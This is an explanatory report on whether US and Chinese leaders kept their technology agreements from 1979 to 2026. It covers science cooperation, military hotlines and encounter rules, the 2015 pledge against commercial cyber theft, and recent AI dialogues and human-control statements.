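# What happened after US and Chinese leaders made technology agreements

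## What these agreements are and how to judge whether they were kept

Since 1979, US and Chinese leaders have made promises to each other about technology. The earliest covered scientific exchange, and later ones covered hotlines, warships and aircraft that meet at sea, and, in 2015, hacking. Since 2023, most new promises have been about artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to an AI dialogue and a line for reporting AI incidents. In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

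Most of the promises that newspapers call agreements, pacts or deals are not in any document that both sides signed. They appear as a sentence in an American fact sheet and a similar sentence in a Chinese list of results, or sometimes only as an official's remark to a television interviewer. Here, "leader-level agreement" means any commitment that the two presidents announce, or that officials announce in their name, whether or not anyone signed it.

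### Promises without signatures

International lawyers distinguish legally binding treaties from non-binding political commitments. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, is now working on a definition of non-binding agreements. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), presented by the chair of the Commission's drafting committee, sets out the current draft. It covers written agreements between states or international organisations that do not in themselves create rights or obligations under international law. Similarly, under US federal regulations (eCFR), a document is not an international agreement if the parties intend it to have "political or moral weight" but not legal force. The regulation's example is the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 accord on security and human rights in Europe.

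A government that breaks a political commitment gives the other side a grievance but, unlike one that breaks a treaty, no legal claim. Political commitments can still matter. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* notes that non-binding instruments may carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance". Governments also use them for major matters. The State Department has treated the Islamabad Memorandum between the United States and Iran, signed in June 2026, as a non-binding instrument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

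The State Department makes non-binding instruments solely under the president's constitutional authority to conduct diplomacy, so they don't need a Senate vote and can be made quickly. But these instruments leave little written record. Since a 2022 amendment to the Case Act, the law on reporting international agreements, the secretary of state must send Congress the text of important non-binding instruments as well as binding ones. The amendment exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The act also requires officials to write down the substance of binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service found no similar explicit requirement for non-binding oral promises.

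The newest promise has no published text. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, is based on a CNBC interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen the day before. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account of the same meeting by China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports Xi's call for AI that "always remains under human control" but does not mention the military in connection with AI. Unless the governments hold an unpublished text, the Shenzhen promise falls outside even the draft UN definition of a non-binding agreement, because it is not in writing.

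### Two versions of one promise

After a summit, each government normally publishes its own account, called a readout, and often a fact sheet or a list of results. The other side does not have to approve the wording, and small differences appear even where both governments plainly mean the same promise.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describe the AI dialogue of September 2026 in almost the same sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints close together. The American version reads "The next exchange will occur by November 2026," while the Chinese version has "in November 2026," so a meeting in mid-October would have satisfied only the American version. In the American version, the two countries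 "established" the dialogue. In the Chinese version, they "agree on the establishment" of it, which could mean that it had yet to be set up.

The two texts also use different terms: the American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the American term. None of the eight items on Xinhua's list mentions such an agreement.

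None of this would stop officials from meeting, but omissions from the readouts matter more. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the first American readout left out Taiwan, a top Chinese priority, and the Chinese readouts played down Iran, a top American one, according to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A commitment is therefore better established when it appears in both governments' texts. When only one side has published it, it helps to note which.

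### Four kinds of commitment

Asking whether China or the United States "kept its word" lumps together promises that call for quite different things.

A **rule of conduct** commits a government to do something or to refrain from it. One example is the 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft, which means hacking to steal trade secrets or intellectual property for the benefit of companies. A government keeps this pledge by stopping the forbidden conduct, even where nobody is watching. How easily outsiders can check depends on the conduct. A warship's crew can film another warship cutting across its bow, but a competent hacker leaves as little trace as possible.

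A **promise to hold talks** requires much less. Officials keep it by meeting at roughly the level and time their leaders announced. In November 2023, at Woodside in California, Xi and President Joe Biden promised government talks on AI, and the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) records a meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results as modest. That is a fair criticism of the talks, but talks that achieve little still fulfil a promise to talk.

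In a **statement of principle**, both governments declare how something should be. The clearest example is the 2024 statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a statement may require no action, because a government that never meant to let software launch a missile complies by carrying on as before. Any breach would happen inside a secret command system, so outsiders can usually check only whether the government's published doctrine and later statements agree with the principle, and whether officials turn it into something more specific. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen promise would work.

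A **communication channel** lets one government reach the other quickly, such as a hotline between presidents or the new channel for AI incidents. Keeping this promise takes equipment, staff, an agreed procedure and, above all, somebody who answers. In quiet times, outsiders can learn at most that the line exists. They find out whether it works in a crisis, when one side may decide not to answer. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Until officials settle those questions, it will be hard to say that either government has failed to use it.

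Many summits produce more than one kind of commitment. The 2015 pledge came with a dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline. Each part needs to be judged separately, because officials can attend every meeting of a dialogue while the hacking it is meant to discuss continues.

### Three questions

The first question about any of these promises is whether the governments held the meetings or set up the bodies it called for. This is usually the easiest question to answer, because governments tend to announce meetings. It may not apply to a bare statement of principle that called for no specific action.

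The next question is whether behaviour changed. Answering it requires some measure of behaviour both before and after the promise. The answer also needs a date, because behaviour can improve for a year and then return to what it was, so a verdict given after twelve months may be wrong after thirty. Governments rarely withdraw from political commitments. More often they let them lapse gradually, as meetings are postponed, breaches go unanswered and officials stop mentioning the subject.

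The last question is whether the agreement caused the change. Suppose hackers in one country break into 100 companies in another country in the first year, 80 in the second and 60 in the third. At the end of the third year the two leaders promise to stop such break-ins, and in the fourth year the number is 40. Break-ins were already falling by 20 a year, so they would have reached 40 without the promise, even though both leaders could accurately say that hacking had fallen by a third since their summit. If the number had fallen to 10 instead, that would be 30 fewer than expected from the earlier trend, and the promise would be a plausible cause of the extra drop.

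Even in this toy case, the result depends on the trend one assumes. Somebody who assumed that hacking was falling by a steady percentage, and not by a steady 20 a year, would have expected about 46 break-ins in the fourth year and might credit the promise with preventing six. Three years of data are too few to show which assumption is right. Arrests, new sanctions or a reorganisation of the agency that employed the hackers may also have affected the number of break-ins around the time of the summit. If officials cut back on hacking while diplomats were preparing the summit, the coming promise caused part of the earlier decline, and comparison with the trend gives the agreement too little credit. The figures also count only break-ins that somebody noticed, so they can fall because hackers have learned to hide better.

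A communication channel or a statement of principle may involve no numbers. The comparison then has to be with what each government was already doing, or had already said it would do, before the leaders met.

### The commitments from 1979 to 2026

The table lists each leader-level agreement, its type, and the form in which the governments made it public. Signed texts are more common in the early rows.

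| Date | Occasion | Promise | Kind | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping, Washington | Cooperation in science and technology, under a joint commission | Promise to hold talks, alongside binding terms | Signed, binding agreement |
| October 1997 | Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin, Washington | A direct line between the presidents; consultations on safety at sea | Communication channel; promise to hold talks | Joint statement; signed agreements in 1998 |
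| November 2014 | Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Beijing | Notice of major military activities; rules for encounters at sea and in the air | Rule of conduct; communication channel | Memoranda between the defence ministries |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi, Washington | No commercial cyber theft; a dialogue and hotline on cybercrime | Rule of conduct; promise to hold talks; communication channel | Separate lists of results |
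| November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi, Woodside | Government talks on AI | Promise to hold talks | Separate readouts |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement of principle | Matching sentences in the two readouts |
| October 2025 | Donald Trump and Xi, Busan | AI as a possible field for cooperation | Statement of principle at most | Chinese readout |
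| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | A dialogue between the two governments on AI | Promise to hold talks | Chinese foreign ministry briefing |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | An AI dialogue, with a meeting in or by November; a channel for AI incidents | Promise to hold talks; communication channel | US fact sheet and Chinese list |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Statement of principle | US Treasury secretary's spoken remarks |

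### Why summits produce promises, and why proof is scarce

Both governments want results to announce when their presidents meet, and in 2026 the presidents planned to meet up to four times. After the May summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged the two sides to prepare for the next meetings and "secure more outcomes of cooperation". Xinhua's September list of outcomes includes the AI dialogue as item seven, between a paragraph on drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. Another item consists of the two presidents recalling that their countries were allies in the Second World War. A non-binding sentence about technology suits such a list because it is quick to produce and commits nobody to spending money. Not all of these sentences are empty, however. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the brief statement on AI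 and nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, which suggests that at least one of the governments thought the words would put it at some disadvantage.

It is often much harder to find out what happened after an agreement than what was announced. States hack in secret, and the American agencies that trace intrusions seldom reveal how they did it. Private security firms publish more, but they see mainly their own customers' networks and sell protection against the threat they describe. China publishes little that could be used to check either source. The public evidence on hacking is therefore mostly American and mostly about Chinese conduct. It can support a confident statement about a particular group of hackers, but the national total remains uncertain. There is even less public evidence on nuclear command. Talks leave a better record, though it can still be thin. Geopolitechs'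 *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes each side's description of their earlier talks on AI, which the Americans called "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called "in-depth, professional, and constructive." These similar descriptions are good evidence that the officials met, but almost no evidence of what they told each other.

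## Earlier agreements on science, hotlines and military encounters

The oldest of these agreements, on cooperation in science and technology, is still in force. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The United States wanted closer ties with China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), the agreement lets the two governments exchange scientists and data and run joint projects, but doesn't oblige them to undertake any. Government agencies have added an estimated 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements under it, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear fusion. A joint commission is supposed to meet every year, but the heads of the two science agencies have typically attended only every other year.

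Supporters of the agreement can point to a decades-long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and to joint influenza research that improved the seasonal flu vaccine, both listed in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. Critics reply that China has been an unreliable partner. The Congressional Research Service notes reports that Beijing withheld influenza strains that the United States needed for vaccines, and that in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. In 2017, American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents from projects under the agreement that Chinese owners had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States. According to China IPR (2025), a specialist blog, the agreement has probably benefited China more over the years, but the United States can gain from it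 now that China leads in various fields.

In June 2018 the two governments renewed the agreement for five years, with amendments on intellectual property and forced technology transfer. When that term ended in August 2023, they signed successive six-month extensions while they negotiated new terms. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024, and on 13 December 2024 officials signed a protocol extending it for another five years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) gives 27 August as the effective date, so there was formally no gap, and the current term runs to August 2029. McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, dates the lapse to 2023, but only the 2018 term ended that year.

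The renewed agreement is much narrower than earlier versions, which applied to universities and students as well as government laboratories and encouraged work in every discipline. According to CSIS, the new text covers only government-to-government work in the hard sciences. It also forbids either side from detaining or harassing anyone involved in cooperative activities, or preventing them from leaving. An annex requires each side to be open with its data if it wants the other's. McKenzie says the agreement excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI.

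Having an agreement in force has not guaranteed much cooperation. The number of scientific papers with both American and Chinese authors has fallen since 2018, when the US Justice Department began a series of investigations into researchers with links to China, although the agreement was in force for nearly all of that time. After the State Department published the new text in April 2025, CSIS called official cooperation "highly constrained". It blamed export controls on both sides, cuts in American research funding, and guidance that stops recipients of US health research grants from sharing the money with foreign partners.

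### Telephone lines and rules for encounters

The military commitments were meant for emergencies. At their October 1997 summit, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised a direct telephone line between the two presidents. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement in April 1998, and Clinton used the line the next month to talk to Jiang after India's nuclear tests. The two defence chiefs signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. Under it, officers from both sides meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement provides a forum for reviewing incidents afterwards, but does not set rules for which ship should give way. A February 2008 agreement gave the defence ministries their own line, the Defense Telephone Link. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and his counterpart, Liang Guanglie, first spoke on it that April.

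In June 2013 Xi Jinping proposed two written arrangements on military conduct to Barack Obama. That December a Chinese naval vessel cut in front of the American cruiser *Cowpens* in the South China Sea and forced it to stop. The defence ministries concluded both arrangements in time for Obama's visit to Beijing in November 2014. One memorandum covers notifying each other of major military activities, and the other sets out how warships should behave when they meet, including how to signal and what to avoid. The ministries added annexes on encounters between aircraft and on using the Defense Telephone Link in a crisis at the September 2015 summit, which also produced the cyber pledge and a separate hotline on cybercrime.

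The crisis annex, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces, sets out an unusually precise procedure for arranging calls. The side that wants a call sends a written proposal with the names of the two officials, the reason, the type of line, and a preferred and an alternative time. It should normally give 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis it need not give any. The other side should answer in writing within 24 hours, and either side may suggest somebody else if the requested official is unavailable. The call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the proposal. Once a year, officials are supposed to review all proposed calls, including those that never happened.

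The annex is also voluntary, and a ministry that declines a call in writing on the day it receives the request has still followed the procedure. Even a call that follows the procedure may come two days after the event, which could be soon enough to settle a dispute over a damaged ship but too late to stop two ships from firing on each other.

### Who called and who answered

The presidential hotline was a year old when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. Washington said the bombing was a mistake. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call from him until 14 May, about a week after the bombing.

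On the morning of 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed there without permission with 24 people aboard. American diplomats spent the day trying to reach Chinese officials. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, got his first meeting, with an assistant foreign minister, about twelve hours after the collision. Chinese authorities held the crew for eleven days and released them after Prueher delivered a carefully worded letter of regret. The two presidents are not known to have used their direct line during the crisis, and George W. Bush and Jiang did not speak by telephone until July. In September, more than five months after the collision, the two countries held a special meeting in Guam under their maritime agreement, then three years old.

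Contact between the two militaries went much better in October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to reassure him. On 31 December the Chinese side asked for another call, which Milley later told the Senate was scheduled for 8 January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. The request shows that the Chinese military does use the telephone when it wants information. The eight-day wait also shows how slowly officials arrange even a call that both sides want.

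In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing regards as Chinese territory. On 5 August China's foreign ministry announced that it was cancelling calls between regional military commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement, and suspending talks on climate change, drugs and other matters. Some military links remained, although Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported that China had cut them all. The announcement did not mention the Defense Telephone Link, and the two defence chiefs met in Cambodia that November. But *Politico* reported that Chinese officers were already ignoring American calls in the week of the visit.

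In the best-documented refusal, China declined a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and its defence minister, Wei Fenghe. The Pentagon had requested the call on 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon announced the refusal on 7 February. Neither government has said when China replied, so it is unclear whether the reply came within the 24 hours set in the annex. Austin did not speak at any length with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024.

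Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room when Americans used them. The cases above fit that description fairly well. But neither government publishes a log of calls, and nearly all of the public evidence comes from American officials, who have more reason to publicise unanswered calls than routine ones.

The 2014 rules on encounters are somewhat better documented, because aircrews film each other. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole decade before. Its 2024 report on the Chinese military described a fall in such behaviour from late 2023. The same rules applied throughout, so they cannot explain both the rise and the fall. The fall coincided with Xi's decision to repair relations with Joe Biden,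 which suggests that Chinese pilots respond more to the state of relations than to the rules. The intercept count, too, is American and covers only Chinese conduct.

### The restoration after November 2023

At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the three kinds of contact that China had cancelled fifteen months earlier, along with talks between senior commanders. Milley's successor, General Charles Brown, spoke to General Liu Zhenli by video in December. The defence policy talks followed in January 2024 and the maritime talks in April. The regional commanders did not hold their call until September, ten months after the summit.

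*U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025), an article in the US military magazine *The Watch*, lists several direct talks between the two militaries, including the commanders' video call, but also says that such talks never restarted, mainly because Beijing was reluctant. The article repeats a narrower and sounder criticism from *Politico*, that these meetings did not give the two militaries a reliable way to reach each other in a crisis, either at the top or between forces at sea.

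Contact also remained easy to interrupt. In November 2024, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, and Beijing cited American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason. This was the first breakdown in military talks in a year, according to Robertson (2024) in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*.

The meetings have continued under Donald Trump. The maritime talks in April 2025 were the first working-level military meeting of his second term, according to Reuters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Malaysia that October and said afterwards that they had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" any problems. The annual defence policy talks followed in December, fifteen months after the previous round. The Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*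 (2025), published under the administration's new name for the Defense Department, lists them as the 19th. The Department of Defense's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024) records that the 18th took place in Beijing in September 2024.

The maritime talks have been held more regularly. Officers met in Hawaii in November 2025 and May 2026, and in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that in Shanghai the two sides reviewed how they had applied the 2014 rules over the year and chose topics for 2027. The 1998 maritime agreement and the 2014 rules were therefore working at the end of 2026, at least in the sense that officials were holding the meetings. The defence telephone line and the presidential line exist, but nobody outside the two governments can say how quickly either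 side would answer a call.

The analyst Paul Buchanan, quoted by Robson (2026) in *Stars and Stripes*, credits Trump's pressure on trade with making room for military cooperation, arguing that "Power respects power". That pressure may help to explain the improvement in 2026, but not the resumption, which began under Biden.

### Why Beijing withholds contact and Washington wants it

In a July 2026 speech at the Chinese embassy, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, argued that open lines of military communication reduce misperception and prevent miscalculation. He said Washington wants them to last "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". The Department of War published the speech as *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*.

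Chinese officials reject that last condition. After the United States shot down the balloon, China's defence ministry said that by doing so Washington had failed to create the right atmosphere for talks. On this view, military talks are part of the political relationship, and a government that has just harmed China should not expect them to continue. At the embassy event, Robson reports, Ambassador Xie Feng welcomed dialogue and named four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. China could cite any of these as grounds for suspending talks again.

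Beijing also has a strategic argument against better crisis communication. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast far more often than Chinese forces operate near the American mainland, and China believes that making those patrols safer makes them easier to continue. American officials say that Chinese counterparts have compared it to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said at a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from waters and airspace near China. If the danger of a collision discourages some patrols, removing that danger puts Beijing at a disadvantage. And because Washington plainly wants the contact more, withdrawing it is an easy way for Beijing to protest.

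Some of the silence may have a simpler cause. Chinese officers have little freedom to speak to foreigners before the leadership has settled its position, and in 1999 and 2001 the leadership needed time to do so. A better hotline would not prevent this kind of delay, which should end within hours or days, as it did in 2001. By contrast, the refusals of 2022 and 2023 lasted for months and came with published reasons.

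The contrast between the governments can be exaggerated. Washington suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken canceled a trip to Beijing because of the balloon, a day before the Pentagon asked for its call. More than 90 channels between the two countries fell dormant during Trump's first term, according to a CSIS count cited by Samaa TV. Kurt Campbell, quoted in The Watch, complained that China has resisted codifying "even basic rules of the road", but China signed the 2014 memoranda, which Xi had proposed. The main difference is that Washington seldom withholds emergency calls between the militaries as a punishment.

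### The military crisis memorandum promised in September 2026

Three days before Xi reached Washington in September 2026, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing better communication channels. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) says that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the memorandum to the Chinese readout. It says that both governments' statements mentioned faster work on military crisis communications and announced a separate channel for AI incidents.

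Neither government has published a draft of a new memorandum. On paper, the 2008 agreement and the 2015 crisis annex already cover much of what it might include, such as who may ask for a call and how soon the other side should reply. A new memorandum would add most if it required each side to answer, or if it connected commanders on the spot, who now have to wait for their capitals.

A joint working group on crisis communication and prevention held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon and the Chinese military held the first meeting of a crisis communications group in October 2020, and if the numbering starts there, the group has met four times in six years. Ten days after the November meeting, a defence ministry spokesperson, Chen Xi, described an "in-depth exchange of views" on carrying out what the presidents had agreed. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense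 establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), which reports these remarks, does not mention the memorandum.

Unnamed sources told the *South China Morning Post* that negotiators were trying to finish a memorandum on preventing military incidents before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing them down. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian news report, relayed this account, which no official has confirmed. If the account is right, this negotiation does not fit the usual picture of an eager Washington and a reluctant Beijing.

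The memorandum appears to be still unsigned. By early December 2026, ten weeks after the promise, neither government had announced a signing, and the Shenzhen summit would have been a natural place to announce one. The Global Times article on the Shanghai talks, published the day after that summit, covers the year's military contacts in detail but does not mention a memorandum. It reports that in Shenzhen Xi was still calling for crisis communication mechanisms to be established. The promise to sign "as soon as possible" sets no date, so neither side has yet broken it. The presidents' next planned meeting, at the G20 summit in Florida, would be an obvious occasion to sign. So would a visit to China by the US defence secretary, which Chen did not confirm when a journalist raised it.

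## The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

The September 2015 summit that set a procedure for crisis calls between the two militaries also produced the most detailed promise on hacking that American and Chinese leaders have made to each other. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would engage in commercial cyber theft. Washington had wanted such a rule for more than two years, while Beijing denied that its hackers committed such theft.

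### The dispute before the pledge

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that a group of hackers had broken into 141 companies in 20 industries since 2006. The hackers took blueprints, test results, pricing documents and executives' emails, and typically kept their access for about a year. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) attributes the thefts to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. The evidence was strong but circumstantial. Mandiant traced the group to networks in Shanghai, two of which serve the district where the unit has its headquarters, and nearly all the hackers it observed used simplified Chinese on their computers. The only other explanation the company acknowledged, which it thought unlikely, was that a second secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

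Obama raised commercial cyber theft with Xi at their first summit, at the Sunnylands estate in California in June 2013. That week, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service. Over the following months, the documents showed that the agency had spied on foreign leaders and on companies, including Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. American officials replied that their agencies spied for national security and did not pass foreign companies' secrets to American competitors. The distinction is real, but it was also convenient because it let American agencies continue everything they admitted doing.

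On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking five companies and a trade union. These were the first American criminal charges against known state hackers. According to the department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage*, one officer stole designs for power-plant pipework from Westinghouse while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. Another took files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld that included its costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade case. The unit also allegedly assigned an officer to do programming for a state-owned steel company, including a "secret" database on the steel industry, an allegation that ties the hackers directly to a commercial customer. For most of the other thefts, the department's summary relies on timing, since the hackers struck while the victim was negotiating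 with a Chinese company or fighting a trade dispute. None of the five officers has stood trial.

China responded to the indictment the same day. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), spokesman Qin Gang called the charges fabricated and said the Chinese government and military had never taken part in cyber theft of trade secrets. He accused American agencies of hacking Chinese companies and universities, citing "publicly disclosed information", evidently the Snowden documents. China also suspended the Cyber Working Group, which the two governments had set up the year before. Washington could not bring the charges to trial, and it could no longer press its complaint through the group.

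### Sanctions and four days of talks

In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that let him impose sanctions on people and organisations involved in serious hacking. On 30 August, less than four weeks before Xi's state visit, *The Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016) describes the leak as an attempt to force action before Xi arrived. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, thought that airing the deliberations did damage, as shown by the title of his article, *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft* (Goldsmith, 2015).

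At about the same time, Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing, where she apparently warned that the summit would suffer unless China curbed the theft. Xi sent an envoy, Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member who oversaw the police and the security services. The White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015) records that he met Rice, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson and the director of the FBI between 9 and 12 September. Fortune (2015) relayed press reports that the two sides reached "substantial agreement" in an all-night session, and that American officials decided not to overshadow the visit with sanctions.

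Obama kept up the pressure in public, calling the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" on 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Meng had arrived only ten days after the report on sanctions, which suggests that the threat helped persuade Beijing to negotiate. But Rice gave her private warning in the same few days as the leak, and there is no good way to tell which had more influence.

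### What the two governments promised

Each government published its own list of results, and the summit's only joint document was about climate change. But negotiators had agreed on the wording about hacking beforehand, and that wording is almost identical in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) and in item 48 of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

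The central sentence commits each government not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. It counts trade secrets and "other confidential business information" as intellectual property, and the latter phrase is broad enough to cover SolarWorld's costs and legal advice. It applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China Daily's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) prints the Chinese wording beside the English. The Chinese is slightly firmer, because its verb means "must not" where the English has "will", and slightly narrower, because it refers to advantages for a country's own companies.

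Elsewhere in the Chinese list, the two countries affirm that states "should not" misappropriate intellectual property for commercial advantage. That line does not mention computers, so it would also apply to a government that bribed an engineer for blueprints. But it describes how states in general should behave, whereas item 48 is a promise by the US and Chinese governments.

In the rest of the cyber text, both governments agreed to answer promptly when the other asked for help with "malicious cyber activities", to help investigate cybercrime, and to curb hostile activity coming from their territory. But cooperation has to be consistent with each country's own laws, and each side reports on the progress of its investigations only "as appropriate", so both have room to refuse.

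They also promised to work on norms, or shared expectations of how states should behave online, and to create a group of senior experts for this work. Both welcomed a July 2015 report by a United Nations expert group, which includes a norm against damaging critical infrastructure such as power grids. Glaser and Vitello say the two presidents promised not to target each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but neither official text contains that promise.

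The governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which was to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help. A hotline would deal with disputes over those requests, such as when one went unanswered. The presidential and military hotlines, by contrast, are for emergencies.

### What "knowingly" and "commercial" leave out

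A government cannot control every hacker in its territory. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama reported Xi as saying that he could not guarantee the behaviour of each of China's 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and said the same of Americans. The word "knowingly" is therefore a reasonable limit, but it makes a breach much harder to prove. If a private hacker in China stole a formula and sold it to a state-owned company, an investigator might trace the theft to the hacker without being able to show that any official knew of it. A government that wanted the formula could also deliberately avoid asking where it came from.

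The pledge covers only commercial theft, so whether it applies depends on the thief's purpose, which is rarely clear from the stolen files. It would cover a hacker who copied a jet engine design for an airliner manufacturer, but not one who copied the same design for an air force. It is less clear whether the pledge applies if the military takes the design for its own use and passes it to a manufacturer two years later. The text does not address that case, appoint anyone to decide such questions or set a penalty for a breach.

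The pledge's largest omission is spying on governments, which was deliberately left out because Washington does it too and did not want to stop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* places the 2014 charges within a wider American effort to establish a rule specifically against commercial spying. Three days before the summit, Xi told an American newspaper that hacking government networks was also illegal, but the pledge contains no such promise. Some Chinese analysts privately criticised Xi for accepting the American distinction between commercial and government spying, according to Glaser and Vitello.

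### The stolen personnel records

The pledge left out intrusions like the most serious one known from that summer. In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on US federal employees, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. OPM (2015) counted 4.2 million people whose personnel files were affected and 21.5 million affected by the theft of background investigations. These investigations cover people who need access to secrets, and the files can include their debts, drug use and foreign contacts. On 23 September, two days before the pledge, OPM raised its estimate of how many people's fingerprints the hackers had taken, from 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

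James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China "the leading suspect" in the theft, though VOA's report of his remarks notes that Washington had not openly accused the Chinese government. In September he told Congress that the theft was a "significant counterintelligence threat" because a foreign service could use the files to expose or blackmail American intelligence officers, according to DW's *After cyber-hack, US fears for spies' security* (2015).

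Even if Chinese state hackers carried out the OPM theft, it would not have broken the pledge, even had they repeated it the week after the summit. The files were not intellectual property or business information, and a spy service would want them for finding spies, which would not benefit any company. Clapper said that if the United States had the chance to do the same, "I don't think we'd hesitate", according to WGBH's *In Data Breach, Reluctance to Point the Finger at China* (2015). CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015) reported that the planned sanctions left out the OPM theft because officials regarded it as traditional intelligence work.

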